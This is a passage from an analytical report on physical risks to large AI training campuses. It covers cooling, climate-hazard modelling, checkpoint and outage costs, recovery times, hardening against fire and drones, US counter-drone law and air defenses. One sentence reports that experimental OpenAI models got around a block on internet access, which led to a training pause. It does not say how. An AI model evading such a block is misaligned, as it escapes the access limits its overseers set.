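Removing 1,000 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take more than 9 million gallons (about 36 million liters) of water a day. Evaporation works best in dry places, which are also the most likely to run out of water. Poree, Mooney and colleagues at S&P Global found that data centers' exposure to water stress, meaning high demand for water relative to supply, is already high in some regions.

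Closed-loop cooling, as at Abilene, avoids that dependence. It works in hot weather as long as the chips can tolerate warm coolant, because coolant at 45°C can still lose heat to air at 40°C. But a 5°C difference is small, so the site needs many radiators, or chillers and the power to run them.

For a large training campus, closed-loop liquid cooling seems the safest of the three in a heat wave, provided the owner pays for the extra cooling and generating capacity. The owner can calculate the power needed for the hottest plausible afternoon and buy it in advance, but can't end a drought, which may last for months. Some designs use dry coolers for most of the year and evaporation only on the hottest days, which saves water, but the site still needs water during a heat wave.

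### A study of 2,595 planned data centers

The climate-risk company XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) is one of the broadest recent attempts to compare sites. It models 11 hazards, including river floods, hurricane winds, storm surge and forest fires, at the locations of 2,595 planned data centers.

XDI's main measure is expected annual damage as a share of the building's replacement cost. A site counts as high risk at 1% or more and as low risk below 0.2%. XDI didn't have engineering plans for most of the sites, so it ran the model twice using standard assumed buildings, first with a low-resilience design and then with an advanced one.

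With low-resilience buildings, 154 sites, or about 6%, were high risk. In the United States, 69 of 1,562 sites (4%) were high risk, and the advanced design cut that share to 1%. Of the 12 sites planned in Louisiana, a third were high risk with the weaker design, mainly because of river floods, and none were with the advanced one. If these results hold, they suggest that good engineering can prevent most of the direct damage in that state, which is encouraging for Hyperion's owner.

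Small sample sizes make the state rankings unreliable. Oklahoma has the highest share of high-risk sites of any US state, but XDI analyzed only eight sites there. The report gives the share as 67% in one place and 63% in another, and five of eight sites would be 63%.

The measure excludes servers, which account for most of a training campus's value. Its 11 hazards also don't include tornadoes, hail or earthquakes. A campus in Texas or Tennessee could therefore be rated low risk without being assessed for the local danger that people there worry about most.

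XDI treats heat separately because heat interrupts work more often than it damages buildings. It rates a site as high risk if heat would cause more downtime than the roughly 1.6 hours a year allowed for a high-tier data center. All the planned sites in Utah, Wyoming, Nevada and Montana were at high risk by this measure, while Texas isn't among the 30 states and provinces with the highest heat risk.

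XDI's result is probably better read as a warning about design in cool places than as evidence that Montana is more dangerous than Texas. The model defines extreme heat relative to the local climate and assumes a temperature at which each site fails. If the model assumed that builders in Montana plan for the state's usual summers, sites there would fail in an unusually hot one, as happened in London.

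XDI also tried to measure the disruption to a site when weather damages the roads, grid and suppliers around it. For a sample of 138 existing and planned data centers in Europe, adding these indirect effects made the expected disruption ten times as large. An increase is consistent with Laura and Ida, since in both storms most of the customers who lost power had no damage to their own electrical equipment.

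The size of the effect is much less certain. The model's average loss was nearly 2% of the year, or about a week of downtime per site. Data centers in Europe are down for far less time than that, so the model either overestimates how often outside failures reach them or underestimates how well their backups work.

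## What is lost when a campus stops and how long recovery takes

A stoppage can cause four kinds of loss: the training done since the last checkpoint, the computing the chips would have done during the outage, any data with no copy elsewhere, and damaged equipment. A power cut usually causes only the first two, while a fire can cause all four.

### Half an hour of work or ten days

*GoCkpt* (2025) explains that a random failure destroys, on average, half the work done between two checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured the loss on a cluster of 504 GPUs. In one phase of training, engineers saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, so the expected average loss was 1.1 hours. The actual average across 23 runs that ended abnormally was 0.98 hours. Some runs lost only a few minutes because staff had stopped them just after a save, while unexpected failures could destroy two or three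 hours of work.

Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save takes time. Suppose a save pauses training for δ hours, failures come every M hours on average, and the job saves every T hours. The share of time lost to saving and repeated work is then about δ/T + T/(2M), which is lowest when T = √(2δM). Engineers call this formula for T the Young/Daly formula.

On the 504-GPU cluster, M, the mean time between failures, was 56.2 hours. If each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be 82 minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs is likely to break down every three hours, which would shorten the best interval to 19 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, as in Meta's job on 100,000 GPUs, the best interval would be 6 minutes. Routine chip failures already force large jobs to save often, so hourly checkpoints are a cautious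 assumption for a campus.

A campus that saves checkpoints every hour loses ten days of computing in a ten-day outage, plus half an hour of repeated work and the time it takes to restart. The repeated work is about 0.2% of the total. It matters much more after a one-minute power cut, when it may take 30 times as long as the cut.

Restarting the software is fairly quick. *PHOENIX* (2026) measured 150 seconds for an ordinary restart from a checkpoint on 64 machines. Larger jobs take longer because the chips first have to re-establish their network connections, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer*. *PHOENIX* cuts recovery to about 30 seconds by swapping in spare machines, but that doesn't help if the whole campus has lost power. After a campus-wide outage, staff also have to restart the cooling, power up the racks in stages and replace whatever has failed. Even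 if that took a full day, a ten-day outage would still account for most of the lost time.

### The price of an idle day

The chips keep losing value while they are off, mainly because newer ones overtake them. Epoch AI puts the cost of a campus at $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment. If that equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, a one-gigawatt campus loses about $16 million in value a day.

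This estimate leaves out the cost of financing and running the site. Epoch AI includes both in a model of a typical gigawatt data center and estimates a total cost of $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or $23 million a day for the whole site. The daily cost rises to about $36 million if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to about $19 million if they stay useful for seven.

At $23 million a day, half an hour of repeated training costs about $500,000, and a ten-day outage costs $230 million. On the model's assumptions, the owner saves only about $1.6 million a day in electricity while the campus is off.

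The computing may be worth much more to the company using it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, or $41 million a day, for Colossus 1 in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has less than a third of Abilene's computing power. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, so the price is a poor guide to the value of an average campus, but it shows what a company may pay when it needs chips quickly.

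Where one company owns the chips and another uses them, as at Abilene, the contract decides who bears the cost of an outage. The owner may have to stop charging rent during the outage, but the user still loses the time.

### How long a training run takes

At least one leading company trains models using far less than a year of a giant campus's capacity. A campus would be hard to do without if each model took most of a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) in training.

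Suppose a campus has 500,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they do 5 × 10²⁰ a second, so 10²⁶ operations take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

The assumed speed is realistic for recent chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that each GB200, the type of chip at Abilene, performed 1.048 × 10¹⁵ operations a second while training a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At that rate, Abilene's 400,000 chips would need 2.8 days. The older H100 reached 0.368 × 10¹⁵, so half a million of those would need 6.3 days.

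A real run would take longer than this. The GB200 test used only 256 chips and 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic would roughly double the time. Larger jobs also lose more time to failures and communication. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, would add time too. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the 10²⁶ figure includes this stage. Much of the stage is spent generating text, which uses a chip's arithmetic units less efficiently.

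A developer is also unlikely to use a whole campus for a single two-day run. Training steps must run in sequence, and beyond some point, adding chips barely shortens each step. At the same speed per chip, 50,000 chips, a tenth of the assumed campus, could do 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. A company that lost the campus could therefore finish such a run at a much smaller site.

Kaplan's figure covers most of one company's models but not some of the largest, and other companies may train with far more. The table shows how long larger runs would take on the assumed campus. The second and third rows are guesses that Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, posted in reply to backslashN.

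| Training run | Operations | Time on 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 2.3 days |
| Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models (guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 days |
| Anthropic's next large model (guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 35 days |
| 2.5 million H100-equivalents for three months | 7 × 10²⁷ | More than 5 months |

The last row is based on a projection in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the largest run in two years could use chips equal to 2.5 million H100s. The three months are an assumption. Kaplan says public estimates of the computing behind Claude have typically been too high, so projections for other companies may also be too high.

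If that projection is right, the largest runs will need several campuses at once. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in the second half of 2026, so a run of the projected size would need three such sites. Losing one would leave the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s, or 88% of what the run needs. At best, the run would continue about 12% more slowly. It would stop completely if the developer hadn't designed it to continue after losing a site.

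### How much computing each company has elsewhere

A company can move a training run only if it has other chips to move it to. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity each leading developer had at the end of 2025 and also lists the capacity of individual sites. Dividing the capacity of a company's largest site by its total gives a rough measure of how much the company depended on that site.

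| Company | Largest location at the end of 2025 | Share of the company's computing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis | About 80–90% |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Up to half |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta, shared with Microsoft | At most 22% |
| Google | New Albany, Ohio | About 5% |

These shares are approximate, since Epoch AI describes its company totals as more tentative than its usual work. It also doesn't track every site. But the differences are large enough to survive a good deal of error. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had nearly everything in one city, while Google had its chips in many places. (Google's total includes chips for its cloud customers and for services such as recommendations, so its AI researchers depended on New Albany somewhat more than the table suggests.)

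The shares have changed since then. Abilene grew from the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December 2025 to about a million in November 2026, so OpenAI probably depends on it more than it depended on any single site a year earlier. xAI has rented out Colossus 1, so it relies even more on Colossus 2.

Anthropic has spread its computing over more suppliers. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller AI company, but warns that contracted capacity may still lack power or permits. A company that loses a campus needs chips that are already running, and these may be of a different type. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and moving a half-finished run from one type to another takes engineering work.

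### What a long stoppage costs

Stopping one campus for a few days would delay a training run by a few days. OpenAI chose a longer delay in 2026, when it suspended training of its advanced models for 11 days, until October 1, after experimental models had got around a block on internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI could still use its chips for other work during that time, so a campus outage of the same length would stop more of its work.

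A longer outage would mostly displace research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. The rest includes final training runs, but researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide what goes into a model, and some of those fail.

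Suppose Anthropic lost half its computing and gave customers priority. If serving them takes a third of the original total, research's share of that total would fall from two-thirds to a sixth, a drop of three-quarters, although customers might notice little. This assumes that the remaining chips can run the same services and that spending is a fair measure of computing.

A long interruption to reinforcement learning could be particularly damaging because much recent progress has come from it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than the first stage because many copies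 of the model can attempt tasks separately, which is an advantage in an outage.

A training run can finish ten days late with the same result, but users can't wait that long for a response. A company would therefore have more reason to pay for backup power or spare capacity if its campus did mostly inference than if it did only training.

### Data with no second copy

Some of Amazon's and Yandex's customers permanently lost data in 2026 because they had no copy elsewhere. A finished AI model is fairly safe because every site that serves it has a copy. But checkpoints of an unfinished training run, records of experiments and specially prepared training data may exist on only one campus.

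Copying a checkpoint to another site is quick enough to do routinely. A dedicated link of 100 gigabits a second could transfer the 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model in about 19 minutes. If the job saved a checkpoint every hour and sent each one immediately, the newest complete copy at the distant site would be 49 minutes old on average. Destroying the entire campus would then set the run back by that much on average, instead of weeks or months, though the company would still need somewhere to continue.

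### How long each part takes to recover

A component's cost is a poor guide to how long a campus will wait for it. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that transformers make up about 5% of a data center's capital cost, generators and turbines 6%, and cooling 4%. Losing any of these can idle the servers, which account for most of the remaining cost.

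| What failed | Likely recovery time |
|---|---|
| Training software, with the hardware intact | Minutes to about an hour |
| Cooling equipment that crews can repair on site | Days |
| Chips | Weeks to install, plus the wait for delivery |
| Buildings | Months for one building, one to four years for a gigawatt campus |
| Large transformers with no spare | Often years |

In the winter of 2025–26, severe weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at the Abilene campus and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware. Only two of the eight buildings were running AI work when the reports appeared, so the loss of computing was probably modest. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that the outage also damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. This single case shows how long a cooling disruption can last, but replacing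 a wrecked cooling plant may take much longer.

Chips can be replaced fairly quickly, though obtaining them is harder than installing them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 Epoch AI found that it took only weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. At that rate, replacing everything at Abilene would have taken four weeks of the world's output. Production has grown since, but other customers have already ordered most of it. A company building several campuses could divert chips from its own later orders, but another site would then be short of them.

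For buildings, Epoch AI found that large campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, though the one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Such forecasts can slip. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt in July 2026, but in September the customer still had only six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI also dates each milestone to the earliest point a site is expected to have reached it, which would tend to make construction look faster than it was.

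Rebuilding should be quicker than building from scratch if the land, permits, roads and power lines are still usable. Replacing one 103 MW building is also a much smaller job than building a whole campus. But chips can't go into a hall without power and cooling, so the slowest necessary repair sets the reopening date. If a fire destroyed a building and the only large transformer serving it, replacing the chips within two months wouldn't get the building reopened any sooner.

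A company also falls behind its competitors during a long rebuild. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would more than triple in a year, and a campus rebuilt after a year with the same computing power would be less than a third as large, relative to the biggest site, as it was before. Installing newer chips could make up some of the difference. The owner would also lose less money if the destroyed chips were already near the end of their useful lives.

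### When replacements aren't for sale

A company with money and access to the market can rent computing while it rebuilds. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows that even a competitor may rent out a whole site. Renting will be expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and an owner that lost a large campus would be trying to rent many chips at once, which would push the price up further.

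Export controls can make recovery much harder. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Russia and China, so a company in either country may be unable to buy replacements legally at any price. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Russia couldn't easily replace the Nvidia A100 chips in Yandex's supercomputers. The chips were five or six years old. An American company that lost the same machines could buy newer, more powerful ones, and might already have been planning to retire the old ones.

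The market price of the chips therefore understates the loss to a company under export controls. Such a company also has more reason to rescue old equipment, as Yandex did when it moved its supercomputers. Chinese companies are in a better position than Russian ones because China makes its own AI chips, but the supply is limited and switching requires adapting software. A company in either country could wait longer for replacement chips than for a new building.

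## Hardening a campus

Hardening means changing a site so that an attack or a natural event does less damage. Some equipment takes so long to replace that an owner may prefer to pay to protect it. The same money could instead go toward keeping attackers away or getting a damaged campus running again sooner.

Fences and guards may keep a saboteur from reaching a large transformer. If the transformer catches fire, a concrete wall beside it can stop the fire from spreading to the next one. Once a transformer is damaged, a spare may shorten the outage from years to weeks.

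IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report mostly about hacking and espionage, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later. This is usually true of physical protection as well, especially spacing, because moving two installed transformers farther apart means rebuilding much of the substation.

### Distance, fences and walls

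Distance is the simplest protection against an explosion on the ground, because the pressure falls steeply as the blast spreads. As a rule of thumb, doubling the distance lets a building withstand about eight times as much explosive. A campus on cheap rural land can put its vehicle checkpoint far from its buildings, but this is much harder in a city. An article reposted by longform.social quotes John Bekisz, who advises data center operators on security, as saying that drones are not the real threat in the United States. The article points to car bombs and smuggled explosives instead.

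A fence delays an intruder, which is useful if guards are watching and can respond. It can't stop a drone, a disloyal employee, or bullets fired from outside.

Reinforced concrete walls can stop bullets, fragments and storm debris. They suit control rooms and switchgear, which need little air. Outdoor cooling equipment is harder to protect because it has to move huge volumes of air. Enclosing Fairwater Wisconsin's 172 fans in concrete, for example, would block their airflow. Walls also don't stop drones that attack from above. Steel mesh lets air through and may stop a small drone, but it wouldn't stop a missile.

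### Fire zones, cooling and substations

Fire walls and separate halls limit how far a fire can spread. In March 2021, a fire at the French company OVH's site in Strasbourg destroyed an entire data center building, according to the trade association AFCOM. Confining a fire to one of the four halls in an Abilene building would limit the equipment loss to about $700 million instead of $2.7 billion. But fire walls work only if the openings for cables, pipes and air are sealed. They also can't keep the other halls running if the fire reaches the utility hall that all four share.

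Sealed cooling keeps smoke away from the servers. A site that cools its halls with outdoor air can install better filters, along with dampers that close when sensors detect smoke. Once the dampers close, the halls will overheat unless staff shut the servers down, so protecting the equipment means interrupting its work. Liquid cooling mostly avoids this tradeoff, though its outdoor pipes and radiators remain exposed.

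To avoid a repeat of the North Hyde fire, the owner of a substation can space the transformers widely, put fire barriers between them and dig pits to catch leaking oil. Walls around the site can block bullets. These measures don't protect the transmission line that feeds the substation.

Putting the whole campus underground would give the best protection against drones, but it would be far slower and more expensive than ordinary construction, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. The radiators and incoming power lines would still have to be on the surface, and an attacker could shut down the campus by hitting them. Underground halls are also more likely to flood.

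### Spare transformers and backup power

Spare transformers are probably the best value of these measures. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus has five large transformers and loses one, which idles a fifth of its chips. At $23 million a day for the whole site, that costs $4.6 million a day. If a spare costs $10 million, it pays for itself by preventing just over two days of that outage. A two-year wait for a replacement would cost about $3.4 billion, so the spare is worth buying even if the chance of needing it is 0.3%.

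Operators might reduce the loss from a destroyed transformer by renting a temporary one or moving some chips. A spare transformer has to survive the event that destroys the original, so it is safer to store it some distance away. A spare already connected beside the others can take over faster but is more likely to burn with them.

Batteries and generators help with anything that cuts off outside power, from a rifle attack to an ice storm, but they are less clearly worth the money than a spare transformer. For a one-gigawatt campus, generators and turbines would cost about $2.3 billion, based on Bernstein's and Epoch AI's figures, and would have to prevent about 100 days of complete outage to recover that. This helps explain why Microsoft left out backup power for the GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta. Backing up only the pumps, storage, network and some of the inference is far cheaper and prevents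 much of the harm.

### Detecting and stopping drones

Cameras, radar, infrared sensors and microphones can all detect a drone. Radio receivers can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. They can also pick up Remote ID, a broadcast of identity and location that most drones in the United States must send. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, commenting on the new federal rule for police, point out that people who intend harm are the least likely to broadcast Remote ID.

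If radar detects a drone two miles away flying toward the campus at 60 mph, the staff have two minutes. In that time they could get people indoors, close the smoke dampers and start saving a checkpoint. Police would rarely arrive in time unless they were already at the site.

Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link to its pilot or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. It doesn't work on a drone that receives its commands through an optical fiber or can fly without outside signals. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) quotes a developer of anti-drone projectiles, which argues that jamming and tracking pushed drone makers in Ukraine toward fiber. The company has a reason to emphasize the limits of jamming, but the technical point is correct.

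Jamming can also disrupt other people's communications. In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, took steps to let police use counter-drone systems (FCC, *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*). The wireless industry group CTIA has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that its staff departed from the Commission's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026).

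Interceptors include nets, guns, lasers, missiles and other drones. They can stop a drone no matter how its pilot controls it, but the wreckage may fall on the campus.

The table rates how much each measure helps with five kinds of event. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Measure | Ground attack | Drones and missiles | Fire | Loss of grid power | Severe weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and fences | Much | Little | Some | None | None |
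| Blast-resistant walls | Much | Some | Some | None | Some |
| Separate halls and fire zones | Some | Some | Much | None | Little |
| Sealed or filtered cooling | Little | Some | Some | None | Some |
| Protected substation | Much | Some | Much | None | Some |
| Spare transformers, stored apart | Much | Much | Much | None | Much |
| Batteries and generators | Some | Some | Some | Much | Much |
| Underground halls | Some | Much | Little | None | Some, but floods are worse |
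| Drone detection | None | Some | None | None | None |
| Jamming and interceptors | None | Some | None | None | None |

### Who may stop a drone over an American campus

A campus owner in the United States may watch for drones but is generally not allowed to stop them. Shooting one down could break the federal law against destroying aircraft. Jamming it, sending it false signals or hacking it could break laws on communications, satellites and computer fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that these laws long restricted police too. Only a few federal agencies had exemptions.

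The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, extended similar powers to state and local police. The Justice and Homeland Security departments set the conditions in an interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026. Police can earn two certificates under the rule. The first, for detecting a drone and warning its operator, requires an online course of about 90 minutes. The second, for disabling a drone or taking control of it (officially called "mitigation"), requires two weeks at an FBI center in Alabama.

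Before disabling a drone, a certified officer must conclude that that particular drone poses a credible threat, and the response must be proportionate. The police must also notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of activating the counter-drone system. A senior official in the police agency must sign a plan for each operation, but a plan for a critical infrastructure site can last up to 365 days, so the police could approve the protection of a campus for a year at a time.

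Data centers can qualify for this protection fairly easily. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), covers threats to "people, facilities, or assets" as well as critical infrastructure, and lets an official at the police agency decide whether a property qualifies. A campus doesn't need a federal designation, but it does need a local agency that is trained and willing, and the owner can't force an agency to be either.

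The owner can't avoid this restriction by hiring experts. Contractors, including private guards, may maintain equipment and give technical support, but they may not decide whether a drone is a threat or operate a system that disables drones. The rule specifically prohibits a company from running the whole system as a service for the police.

Trained officers are still scarce. By July 1, 2026, the FBI center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. Keeping one certified officer on duty around the clock takes about five people, so those 61 could cover 12 sites. An FBI official quoted by ASIS International expects to train about 150 people a year. At that rate, training enough officers for 100 campuses would take more than three years, even if the center trained no one else. The official also says a local mitigation program can often cost around $500,000. The FBI expects most agencies to settle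 for detection. Crenshaw and Roberti want the attorney general to open more training sites.

The shortage was serious enough that the Justice Department temporarily relaxed enforcement. In June, its *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) told federal prosecutors not to charge police who detected drones without the required training if they did so before December 1, a deadline that has now passed.

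### What counts as lawful detection

Radio detection was legally uncertain because some receivers can intercept communications. In October, Crenshaw and Roberti warned that the uncertainty could discourage campus owners and other companies from using receivers they had relied on for years. A Justice Department legal opinion dated November 24 settled part of the question. IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026) reports its main conclusions:

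- Sound, camera, infrared and radar detection generally doesn't violate the federal surveillance laws, because it detects the drone itself.
- Monitoring the radio spectrum and receiving Remote ID broadcasts is generally lawful too.
- Intercepting the contents of other drone transmissions can violate the Wiretap Act unless an exception applies.

The last category has to be judged case by case, and state eavesdropping laws may be stricter. The distinction is partly technical. The Department of Defense's *Guide for the Science of Counter UAS Operations* describes signal fingerprinting, which identifies a type of transmitter from how it sends a signal, without examining the message.

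The DOJ opinion interprets existing laws for police and gives nobody new power to disable drones. Its reasoning about cameras and radar should also reassure private owners, since those devices don't intercept communications. Charles Werner, director of the nonprofit DroneResponders, calls the opinion a "good first step" in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026).

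| Who | Cameras, radar and Remote ID | Intercepting control signals | Disabling a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus owner or private guards | Generally yes | Legally risky | No |
| Police with the online certificate | Yes | Yes, with approved equipment | No |
| Police with the mitigation certificate | Yes | Yes, with approved equipment | Yes, against a credible threat |
| Authorized federal agencies | Yes | Yes, within their legal powers | Yes, within their legal powers |

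### Closing the airspace above a campus

In May 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed letting owners of critical sites apply for a ban on most drone flights overhead. The ban would be harder to qualify for than police protection. A data center would be eligible if losing it could debilitate national security or critical government operations, or several other essential sectors across a region or the country. An internet exchange that carries at least a terabit a second at peak would also be eligible.

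A campus that runs services for banks and hospitals might meet this test, but one that only trains models would probably struggle to, because losing it would mostly delay future products. Its electrical equipment might still qualify separately. The proposal covers power plants of at least 500 MW and substations of at least 500,000 volts, or 345,000 volts in the ERCOT region. Stargate Frontier's planned 2,582 MW plant would be large enough, while Abilene's existing gas plant would be too small. The applicant would still have to show that the restriction was necessary.

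The FAA's proposed drone ban would usually cover only the airspace within the property line, up to 400 feet above the ground. It would not physically stop drones or give the owner the right to interfere with them. Approved commercial operators could still cross this airspace if they broadcast Remote ID and notified the site. Drone industry groups want the final rule to preserve access for work such as inspections and farming, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*.

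Attackers can ignore a ban on drone flights, but most harmless pilots would stay away, leaving guards fewer drones to investigate. The police rule also counts flying in restricted airspace as one sign of a credible threat, which could make it easier for an officer to justify acting. The FAA estimates that restrictions over more than 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site, which is trivial for a campus.

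On November 9, the departments of Homeland Security, Transportation, War, Energy and Justice agreed on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone systems. The agreement followed a surge of unauthorized flights over sensitive American sites (Vincent, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026). The FAA will assess each proposed system and can restrict the surrounding airspace if it thinks the system needs more safeguards (Newsroom America, *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force*, 2026). The agreement should speed up federal deployments, but it doesn't change what a campus owner may do.

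### Should governments provide air defenses?

Police with jammers might stop a hobbyist's drone, but they couldn't stop the kind of attack that hit Yandex. That would take military air defenses. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that the internet depends on. The case for placing air defenses around large campuses rests on four premises:

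1. Losing a campus would harm the country as well as its owner.
2. The owner can't defend it against a military attack.
3. Air defenses would prevent a good deal of the damage.
4. They would do more good there than at other sites, or than other ways of spending the money.

The second premise is the strongest. As CSIS observes, technology companies don't have armies or air defenses. Martin notes for the Council on Foreign Relations that Amazon can't reasonably assure its Gulf customers that the attacks won't happen again.

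The public's loss from an outage depends on what the campus does. Losing a one-gigawatt training campus for a month costs about $700 million, mostly to the companies that own and use it. The public loses more if the campus runs hospital systems or military software, or if the country has few other campuses. But a government that defended a campus for military reasons would confirm to an enemy that the campus was a military objective. The air defense battery would be a lawful target whatever the status of the campus, and it would stand close to the buildings it was protecting.

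Air defenses reduce damage more reliably than they prevent it entirely. If each drone independently has a 90% chance of being stopped, a ten-drone attack still has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, but on average only one arrives instead of ten. That helps a lot if the campus can survive one hit, so air defenses are much more useful at a site that also has fire walls and spare equipment. If one hit on shared equipment would stop the whole campus, air defenses mostly just delay the shutdown.

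The fourth premise is the hardest to defend in the United States. The FAA's scenario of more than 9,000 eligible sites includes refineries, nuclear plants and prisons, and many of their owners could make a similar case. Interceptors guarding a campus in Texas would also be unavailable to troops or cities already under attack.

False alarms are a serious problem near civil aviation, and Memphis, home of Colossus 2, has one of the world's busiest cargo airports. Suppose 100 campuses each see ten harmless drones or light aircraft a day, and the defenders wrongly fire at one in every thousand. Between them, they would fire at a harmless aircraft about once a day. Human checks could greatly reduce that number, but they take time, and a drone may be only two minutes away. An alarm can disrupt flights even if nobody fires. The FAA notes that the 2018 drone incident at London's Gatwick Airport led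 to more than 1,000 canceled flights and affected over 140,000 passengers.

People also object to spending public money to protect some of the world's richest companies. Governments defend private property in wartime without charging the owners, but free protection for one site would encourage companies to build larger campuses in more dangerous places, since taxpayers would carry part of the risk. IAPS makes the opposite point about cyberattacks, arguing that companies are likely to spend too little on security because they don't bear all the harm to society. The same should be true of physical attacks that harm the public.

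Making the owner pay for the protection a campus needs because of its size and location would partly solve both problems. A government could require fire separation and spare transformers as a condition of a permit, and charge a fee for any air defenses it assigned to the site. The public would still pay for ordinary national air defense.

For now, dedicated air defenses around American campuses seem a poor use of money. Small groups do pose some threat. In the summer of 2026, police arrested five men accused of planning to use drones with explosives around a White House event, according to Newsroom America's *DHS and Four Federal Departments Expand Interagency Effort to Counter Drone Threats* (2026). But police work and short-range protection are better suited to such groups, and an open attack by a state remains very unlikely. The case for air defenses is much stronger in the Gulf, where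 Iran has already struck data centers and the UAE is reportedly reconsidering its plans for the Stargate campus.

### Do spares and backups buy more than armor?

A spare transformer is useful whatever destroyed the first one, including an attack that the armor wasn't designed to stop. Kroll's *Data Center Security* takes the related view that companies should judge their security systems by resilience, not by the amount of equipment installed.

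Hardening is easiest to justify when a cheap measure prevents a long outage, as spare transformers and copies of checkpoints at another site do. A full set of backup generators is harder to justify, because a campus used only for training may never need them enough to warrant the cost. For a server hall, fire walls are better protection than spares, since nobody keeps $2.7 billion of servers in storage while they lose value every day.

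Repeated attacks also weaken the case for relying on spares alone. Spares run out, as Yandex's spare capacity did, and each repair gives the attacker a new target. A campus within range of a hostile state therefore needs walls and air defenses as well as spares. In Texas or Louisiana, storms, fires and equipment failures are far more likely than missiles, so a sensible owner would buy the spares first and then build walls around the few pieces of equipment that every building depends on.

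## How physical risk affects where campuses are built

A developer choosing a site mainly wants a lot of electricity soon, along with cheap land, low taxes, fiber connections and local consent. Physical risk affects the choice mostly through the reliability of the electricity supply. Microsoft, for example, says it chose its Atlanta site with resilient power in mind.

Sites with power are scarce. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of planned data center projects. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. A developer that has found a site with power, permits and willing neighbors won't easily give it up because of storm risk.

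Tax breaks can also outweigh weather risk in the choice of site. Louisiana exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. At the state's 5% rate, the exemption saves about $1.3 billion on the $26 billion of servers and network equipment in a one-gigawatt campus.

### The UAE campus

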